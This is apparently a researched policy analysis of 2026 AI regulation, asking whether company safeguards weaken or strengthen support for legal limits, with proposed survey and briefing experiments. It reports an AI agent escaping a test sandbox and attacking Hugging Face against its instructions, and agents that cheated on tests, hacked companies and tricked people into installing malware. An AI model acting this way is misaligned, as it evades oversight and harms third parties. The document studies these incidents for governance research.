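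The requirement resembles existing company policies because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already been publishing such frameworks for more than a year. That made the requirement easy to write and hard to call impractical. Anthropic supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. This is good evidence that voluntary practices can lead to legislation, although the resulting legislation mostly created a duty to publish.

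SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk above which a company must stop. If a company commits to a pause in its framework, the state can enforce that commitment, but the company can also rewrite the framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. A company may respond by promising the state less than it promises the public. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he expects companies to write one submission for the law and another "for real" when they need to.

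New York came closer to limiting release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's disclosure law, which was modelled on what companies already did and had become the obvious compromise. This is probably the best legislative example of a milder measure displacing a limit on release, although ordinary industry pressure and the wish for consistent rules in both states could have produced the same result.

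The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model, or put it on the market, only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment covers training as well as release. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as in a safety framework, and signing is voluntary; Meta refused to sign. The AI Act behind the code gives the European Commission a firmer power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

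These laws therefore mainly require disclosure, with the partial exception of Europe's. This resembles the results of experiments on cage-free eggs, in which companies' announcements could raise support for a law requiring what the companies had already done.

The White House opposed even a disclosure requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican bill in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans. A state House committee had already passed the bill without dissent when, in February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill then died in the Senate.

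### June 2026

Amodei's June essay explains why Anthropic had supported transparency and no more. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would reveal the risks as they emerged, and legislators could then write laws to address them precisely.

He now thought transparency was not enough. His framework would require independent tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order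 on AI to go further and make tests compulsory. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, notes that California and New York already required safety frameworks and reports on individual models.

The reason he gave was that models had become more dangerous, not that safeguards had worked or failed. His main example was Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which he said proved that AI had strategic consequences for nations. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

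Safeguards also give Anthropic a commercial reason to want the proposed test. Axios published its report on June 10, a day after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale behind new classifiers. Anthropic had just shown how to release such a model with filters, so it could expect to pass a test that a less careful competitor would fail. However, the test would also give officials the power to stop Anthropic's most valuable products.

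Congress was considering a milder plan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the early June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The Hugging Face incident in Congress

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack began during an internal test of hacking ability. The barrier around the test failed, and so did the training that should have kept the agent to its task. Filters on customers' requests were not involved because the test had no customer.

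Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require large developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and it could order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

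Lieu and Moran may have had most of their bill ready before the Hugging Face attack and used the failed safeguard to get attention for it. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack started inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it. Two days is also a short time to write a bill and find a sponsor in the other party.

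Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act on the same day. It grew out of their June draft, so the incident can't have been its origin. Obernolte's stated reasons in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) are the speed of AI's progress, protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and continued American leadership. The bill would have required audits and incident reports and stopped states from adding their own obligations on those subjects.

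The incident's effect on Amodei is easier to trace because he described it. His September essay gave two reasons for slowing down: the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. The attack did little damage, but he reasoned that a more capable group of agents that ignored instructions in the same way could do a great deal. He feared that such a group might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

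This is the clearest case in 2026 of a failed safeguard leading someone to call for a limit on training. The limit and the safeguard also address the same danger. A chatbot jailbreak wouldn't have supported the argument nearly as well, because a better filter would have been an adequate answer.

### The September accord and Trump's refusal

Amodei's plan in September had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support, since competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

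Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on September 14 that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Trump rejected the call for regulation within hours of the industry leaders' appeal. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), his main objections were that AI is critical to global competition and drives the American stock market. Neither objection depends on how well safeguards work. The White House had opposed Utah's much weaker bill seven months earlier, so it is very unlikely that good filters turned it against federal limits.

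Safeguards did shape Trump's alternative. Later in September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but left room for future regulation. Trump also encouraged what he called "self-policing".

The accord is the nearest thing in AI policy to the industry-wide agreement in the tuna experiments. The bills became stronger during the autumn, when we would have expected interest in legislation to fade if the accord had satisfied Congress. But Democrats also won large majorities in both houses that November, so the accord might have slowed the push for legislation before the election revived it.

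The government was involved in release decisions even though Trump refused to legislate. His administration had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and his executive order called on companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before their other trusted partners. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set a December 31 deadline for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. They think a licensing law would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Amodei, by contrast, asked in his framework for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, which a company can want as much as it wants safety.

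### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft wouldn't have required evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

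In June, by contrast, Anthropic had proposed a public framework that would have let the government block a model after an independent assessment found an unacceptable risk. An imminent catastrophe is much harder to prove than an unacceptable risk, particularly before a model's release. The Decoder reports that the framework would have let Congress override state law only with a federal system at least as strict.

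None of the bill's reported terms depended on whether safeguards had worked. But good safeguards would have helped a company in court, because officials would have found it hard to show that a well-filtered model was about to cause a catastrophe. The company could also have believed that only a modest bill would get past a hostile president. That would explain the weaker blocking power better than it explains the override of state laws.

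### The proposals of November 30

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei asked for government powers over training as well as release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk. The blocking power he proposed in June covered only the release of a model.

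Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives more detail on the CEO's five principles for regulation. Companies would assess the risks when they start training a leading model and when they start using it internally, not just when they sell it. After a large jump in capability, they would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. The authorities could also stop companies from training or deploying a model that reached a certain capability without matching safety and security.

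The last of these is an if-then commitment written into law. Anthropic had dropped its own version in February because it didn't want to stop while its competitors carried on. A law would remove that objection by stopping them all, at least within the United States. The design of the limit Anthropic now wanted seems to have come from its experience with safeguards. This is a more specific kind of crowding in than a general rise in concern.

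His stated reason was that voluntary safeguards can't bind everyone. Even if Anthropic and most of its competitors operated safely, he wrote, a single company's defection could put the public at risk. This argument gets stronger as Anthropic's own safeguards improve, because a larger share of the remaining danger then comes from other companies.

Amodei also changed his position on state laws. He wrote that a federal bill should be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

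On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proven safeguards before systems cross each new threshold of capability. They say the aim is to preserve human control and individual freedom, and do not cite the success or failure of existing safeguards. They also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, provided the safeguards are in place.

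Under both proposals, a limit lasts until the safeguards are good enough, so it matters a great deal who decides when they are. Amodei's essay gives that decision to a public authority under a defined procedure, unlike the policy Anthropic wrote for itself.

### The December bills

By December 4, Congress had three main proposals on the most advanced models. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the last point a remarkable shift. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. In November, Trahan announced that she would rewrite that clause to leave stricter state laws in force.

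| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Approval needed for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
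| Pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | CAISI can limit the growth of capabilities or what goes into development |

The SAFE AI draft appears to be the proposal most influenced by failed safeguards. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well. Its evaluators would test models before internal use, so it would also cover unreleased models. Better filters on customers' requests wouldn't satisfy either requirement. However, its sponsors may have had several incidents in mind, and most of the draft wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

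The MONITOR Act's licence, by contrast, could make safeguards more valuable to companies, because a developer that needs approval has a strong incentive to show the regulator an excellent filter. If the regulator looked mainly at misuse, it could approve models whose worst dangers come from something else.

The election is another possible explanation for all three bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In the same week as the new bills, senators were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. AP quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying the scandal proves that the heads of technology companies can't be trusted without laws. Her argument is about executives' character, so better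 filters would not answer it.

Industry also opposed strict state laws on grounds other than safeguards. The CCIA argued in 2025 that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument that safeguards make limits unnecessary was thus surprisingly rare in the public debate of 2026. Opponents of limits talked mostly about cost, competition and consistent rules. Safeguards may still have reassured legislators who never said so publicly.

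### Whether the pacing proposals head off regulation

After the September essay, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, welcomed the call to slow down. But she warned that it could be "self-serving", an effort to preempt government regulation as pressure mounted in Congress and among the public. She asked who would choose the embedded evaluators, and why a body under industry control should make decisions that affect everyone. She wanted the government itself to call for a slowdown, which would dispel some of the mistrust.

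This is a charge of forestalling, as the earlier models use the term. The September accord fits the charge fairly well, as does the part of Amodei's plan in which companies set standards among themselves.

His stated view of regulation doesn't fit the idea that safeguards reduce support for limits. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the September essay as saying that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", because laws take time. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

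He also asked for more than Anthropic was doing. The company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one, while the law he proposed would require 60 to 90 days. A company trying to forestall such a law would have presented the 14 days as enough. It would not have asked for an authority that could stop its training runs, or insisted on remaining liable in court.

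But a company that expects a veto can get credit for supporting almost any restriction without having to follow it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. The leaked bill is better evidence of Anthropic's position, because the company wrote it for legislators and not for the public. It was weaker than what Anthropic had asked for openly. Anthropic's promise to revise the wording, and Amodei's support for a federal floor six weeks later, came only after the criticism.

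Ramos's charge doesn't quite cover a middle possibility. Anthropic may sincerely want a binding law but also want one that suits it, with tests it expects to pass and thresholds its competitors find harder to meet. That would still lead to regulation, but the law might be strongest on the dangers the company already handles well.

The evidence so far makes the charge plausible for the voluntary accord but weak for the November proposals. The leaked bill is the best reason not to dismiss the charge. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the companies will then have to say which clauses of real bills they support. If Anthropic's lobbyists defend a power to block training when a committee tries to remove it, the November essay was sincere. If they ask for the imminent-catastrophe standard again, Ramos was largely right about Anthropic.

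## Studies that would tell the explanations apart

In 2026, AI companies strengthened their safeguards while Congress moved towards stricter limits on training and release. The safeguards may have encouraged those limits, held them back or made no difference. Safeguards and limits could also have a *common cause*, if more capable models led companies to build better filters and legislators to write stricter bills without either affecting the other. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

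| Explanation | Public ratings of limits | Company delays | Legislators' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Fall when people learn about safeguards, even if nobody has to choose | Companies with good filters release sooner, even when the main danger is one that filters don't reduce | Legislators who learn about safeguards back fewer limits |
| Crowding in | Rise when people learn about safeguards | Companies with good filters wait longer over dangers that filters don't reduce | Legislators who learn about safeguards back more limits |
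| Menu effect | Stay the same, but fewer people pick a limit when safeguards are the alternative | Companies offer safeguards instead of a delay if a regulator accepts either, and otherwise wait as before | Legislators prefer a safeguards bill, but return to the limit if that bill fails |
| No effect | Stay the same, as do choices | Depend on danger and competition, not on filters | Stay the same |
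| Common cause | Rise along with safeguards over time, but don't change when people learn about safeguards | Longer for more capable models, which also have better filters; no link among equally capable models | Change after incidents and new capabilities, whether or not companies have added safeguards |

Several explanations can be true at once. If safeguards lowered support by five points among Democrats and raised it by five among an equal number of Republicans, a study that reported only the average would show no effect.

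### A survey experiment

The public's reaction is the easiest to test. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to four groups and give each group a different text.

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| No information | A passage of similar length about how AI companies charge for their products |
| Existence | "Leading AI companies use filters to block dangerous requests, monitor how people use their models, and close the accounts of people who misuse them." |
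| Performance | The existence text, plus: "Experts spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one company's filters, and none found a way to defeat them completely." |
| Gaps | The existence text, plus: "Filters can't stop someone who steals a model or downloads an unprotected one. They also can't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company." |

Everyone then rates two policies separately, in random order, on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The training limit would stop companies from training models more powerful than today's until independent experts confirm that people can control them. The release limit would require government approval before a company releases its most powerful models. Respondents can also say they don't know.

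Respondents also say how dangerous they think AI is, how much of the danger safeguards remove, and how much they would lose under each limit. These answers measure *R*, *s* and *c* in the citizen model, so they could help explain a change in support. The questions come last so that they can't influence the ratings.

Suppose that 60 percent of the no-information group support a limit, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 55 percent. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, known as 80 percent power. Each group then needs

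*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 people.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent power. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.05 is the fall in support. Because the formula squares the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people.

Four groups of 1,530 people would total 6,120. But comparing three groups with the no-information group creates three chances of a false positive, and a strict correction for this raises the required size of each group to about 2,040.

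Comparing two effects takes more people. To find out whether the fall in support is five points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, researchers must estimate support among informed and uninformed people in each party. Chance affects four estimates instead of two, so each of the four groups needs about twice as many people, roughly 3,060, or 12,240 in total. Comparing the effects on the training limit and the release limit takes fewer people because the same people rate both. If the correlation between their two answers is 0.5, about 1,530 per group is again enough.

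The nearest existing experiment, on AI that might have experiences of its own, was much smaller. Dreksler and colleagues told 260 members of the public that safeguards were in place and gave 250 others no information about them. Support differed by 7 points between the groups, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2-point fall to a 15-point rise. With groups of that size, researchers would miss a real 5-point change about four times in five.

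### Reading the survey results

Crowding out is less likely if the performance group rates the limits as highly as the no-information group does. With 1,530 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points, so a result near zero would make a five-point fall unlikely. Crowding in would be doubtful if support didn't rise in any group that read about safeguards. A clear change in either direction would rule out "no effect" and show that a menu effect or a common cause can't be the whole explanation, because participants didn't have to choose between policies and were assigned at random to read about safeguards or not.

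Asking about the two limits separately helps show whether people are responding sensibly. If the performance text lowers support for the release limit but not for the training limit, people are probably matching each measure to the danger it addresses. If support for both falls equally, and stays just as low in the gaps group, safeguards are reassuring people about dangers the safeguards don't reduce.

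A test for a menu effect needs two more groups. One chooses between the release limit and no new rules, and the other can also choose mandatory filters, alone or together with the limit. Both groups then rate the limit by itself. If fewer people choose the limit when filters are available but its rating stays the same, the drop is a menu effect. The June 2026 poll on a ban and guardrails did not include a separate rating.

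The main weakness of the survey is that respondents may already assume AI companies have safeguards, in which case a null result would show only that a reminder has no effect. Researchers could add a group that reads, truthfully, that some companies publish powerful models with safeguards that barely hinder misuse. If support for limits is much higher in that group, the assumption that safeguards exist may be reducing support.

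### Officials and company staff

Studies need separate samples of officials and company staff, because these groups may react differently from the public. In the voluntary-programme experiments, support for regulation fell about half as much among officials as among Audubon supporters. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did, and a stronger preference for government over companies.

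Officials are hard to recruit in large numbers. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) invited 10,200 American officials from a list of 62,158, and 923 completed the survey, according to *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* At that rate, recruiting 6,120 officials would take about 67,600 invitations, more than the whole list. Federal officials made up 23 percent of those invited but only 11 percent of those who finished, so even a large sample would contain few people who work on federal AI bills.

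Asking officials for their views both before and after they read the text would reduce the number of participants needed. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7, each group needs about 780 people instead of 1,530. The first question could change how people react to the text. Malhotra and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 200 people per group and found no sign of it, although a modest effect could go undetected in groups that small.

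Local officials are easier to reach than members of Congress, but they are a doubtful substitute. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found that 57 percent of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent didn't feel well enough informed to make them.

Staff at AI companies already know that filters exist, so a text telling them this would be useless. Researchers could instead describe an imaginary next model, randomly vary how well its filters work, and ask whether the company should release it and whether the law should require approval. Recruitment would again limit the study. Dreksler and colleagues offered published AI researchers a $50 voucher, and 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation took part. With 400 staff split into two groups, a study could reliably detect only a fall in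 support of about 14 percentage points or more. Staff might also give their employer's position instead of their own unless the survey were anonymous.

### Before and after launches and failures

An *event study* compares an outcome shortly before and after an event. Here the events would be launches of safeguards and publicised safeguard failures. The outcome would be support for the training limit and the release limit, measured by a weekly poll with fixed wording.

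The poll also needs a comparison question that news about safeguards shouldn't affect, such as whether the government should license new nuclear power plants. Suppose support for the release limit falls from 60 to 56 percent after a launch, while support for nuclear licensing falls from 50 to 49. The estimated effect of the launch is then a fall of three points, because something else probably moved both answers by one point. A second comparison question, about AI and jobs, would help measure changes in general alarm about AI.

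Polling 1,530 people a week for two weeks before and two weeks after an event would give 3,060 answers per question in each period, enough to detect a five-point change relative to the comparison. Eight weeks of earlier polling would show whether answers to the two questions normally move together, and three more months of polling afterward would show whether the effect lasts.

The comparison matters because opinion about AI can change quickly on its own. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. A researcher who only compared opinion before and after a filter was introduced could easily mistake such a trend for the filter's effect.

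Crowding out would look unlikely if support for limits neither fell after launches nor recovered after failures. Crowding in would look unlikely if support didn't rise after launches. A menu effect alone couldn't explain any change in these ratings. A change that followed only news about safeguards would be evidence against "no effect".

To test for a common cause, researchers could compare the effect of reports of a broken filter with that of equally prominent reports of a dangerous new capability in which no safeguard failed. If both raise support for limits by the same amount, the danger itself probably explains the increase. If the reports of a broken filter raise it more, people had been relying on the filter, and a common cause isn't enough to explain their views.

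The main threat to these studies is that events coincide, partly because companies choose when to announce them. A new filter often comes with a more capable model, as it did with Fable 5, so the same news can both alarm and reassure people. The effect of filters would be easier to isolate when companies update them on an existing model, but few people hear about those updates.

Autumn 2026 would be a particularly bad period to study because the midterm elections and Anthropic's stock market listing both fell within two weeks of Fable 5.2's launch. A shorter window wouldn't always help, because OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website.

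Legislators' statements from these months are no easier to interpret. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated September 3, calls recent reports of AI agents a "warning shot". It mentions agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, so we can't tell which report mattered most. The signatories were the lead sponsors of state AI safety laws, so the statement isn't evidence that the incidents changed their minds.

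Existing polls are too infrequent for this design. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues point to a lack of data tracking opinion on AI over time. In one series they use, the polling company YouGov asks 460 to 568 working Americans twice a year whether they worry about their jobs being automated. The series can show a slow trend but not the effect of one launch, and it includes no question about limits on AI. A new poll could at least reuse wording from their AI SHARE database, which holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies.

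The surveys of local officials have the same weakness, with only one in 2022 and one in 2023.

### Briefings for legislators

Legislators' public positions are easier to observe than their private opinions, so researchers could record which AI bills each legislator sponsors, arrange briefings on AI, and count sponsorships again three months later. Legislators who accept a briefing may already care more about AI than those who decline, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Researchers should instead randomly assign what each legislator is told.

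*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) showed that briefings can be randomly assigned to legislators. A staff member in an American state legislature briefed 76 legislators on bills about military veterans. Each legislator heard about four of 16 bills, chosen at random. Legislators sponsored or cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they heard about and 8.1 percent of the others. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and legislators briefed on that bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. This result comes from only one bill, but it suggests that briefings can also reduce support.

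An AI study should give every legislator a briefing of the same length on the same bills, and randomly vary only whether it covers safeguards and their gaps. A neutral briefing tended to raise support for a bill, so comparing briefed legislators with unbriefed ones would mix the effect of learning about safeguards with the effect of learning anything about AI policy.

The main threat to an experiment that briefs legislators is that they talk to each other. Zelizer found that an officemate's briefing had nearly 80 percent as much effect as a direct one. If a briefing about safeguards lowered a legislator's support for a limit by five points, it could lower an officemate's by about four, and comparing the two would show a fall of only one point. Researchers should therefore assign everyone in an office, and ideally everyone in a legislature, to the same briefing.

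Crowding out would be in doubt if legislators who heard about safeguards sponsored limits as often as legislators who hadn't, and crowding in would be in doubt if they didn't sponsor limits more often. A clear difference in either direction would count against "no effect", and against a common cause as the full explanation. A menu effect would be unlikely if legislators who turned to a safeguards bill still didn't support the limit after the safeguards bill had failed.

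A single legislature has too few members and too few AI bills for a precise answer. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to send randomly varied emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Expert information raised engagement, such as clicks on links, by 28 percent, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure legislators' positions, but a new study could. If 8 percent of offices would normally sponsor a limit, a study of 7,300 offices split into two equal groups could detect a change of about 1.8 percentage points. This assumes every state has a suitable bill. An email will also probably change fewer minds than a meeting.

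Campaigners have already briefed many legislators, but they did not choose them at random. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Britain, it asks the people it briefs to sign a statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" (*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 2026). It reported 125 signatories by May 5, 2026 (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 2026).

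These figures make it plausible that briefings can win public support for regulation. But ControlAI combined the information with a request to sign, so we can't separate the effects of the two. The statement also doesn't distinguish a limit on training from compulsory filters. Sponsoring a specific bill would be a better measure. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. But such bills very rarely become law in Britain, so a lawmaker can sponsor one without expecting it to take effect.

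### Release delays at different companies

A study could measure how long companies wait between first using a model internally and releasing it to the public. Researchers would need to define "mature" safeguards in advance, for example by how many hours outside experts need to get past them. They would then measure how much a company's delays changed after its safeguards matured, and subtract any change over the same period at companies whose safeguards had not matured.

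Good filters may make a release safer, so a shorter delay alone isn't evidence of crowding out. The most informative models are those whose main danger filters don't reduce, such as a tendency to ignore instructions. If companies with mature filters release these models no sooner than other companies do, that counts against crowding out. If they also wait no longer, crowding in looks doubtful too. Any clear difference in delay between the two groups, for equally capable models, would count against "no effect" and against capability as a common cause. Testing for a menu effect would require comparing releases under a regulator that accepts filters instead of a delay with releases under one that doesn't. If mature filters changed delays by the same amount under both, a menu effect couldn't be the reason for the change.

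The main problem is that cautious managers may both build good filters and wait longer, which would make filters appear to lengthen delays. Following the same company over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because managers can become more cautious over time.

There are also very few cases. Suppose researchers found 12 comparable releases with mature safeguards and 12 without, and delays had a standard deviation of 30 days. The smallest difference they could reliably detect would be about 34 days, which is nearly as long as some of the delays. Several releases would come from the same company, which would make the estimate less certain.

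Leaving out models that never reach the public would make companies look quicker to release than they are. Mythos Preview, for example, went to selected partners 42 days after Anthropic's staff got it, but the company then released a newer model to the public instead. Researchers should include such models and record each delay as unfinished when the company replaced the model.

Companies' system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks describe many safeguards and test results, and release dates are public. But these documents rarely show when a model was ready or how much of the wait before release was for safeguards, so outsiders can't tell a finished model that a company held back from one that still needed work. California already requires the largest developers to report on new models when they release them. If it also required the date of first internal use, the date the model was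 otherwise ready and the reason for any wait, researchers could start to tell these cases apart within a few years.
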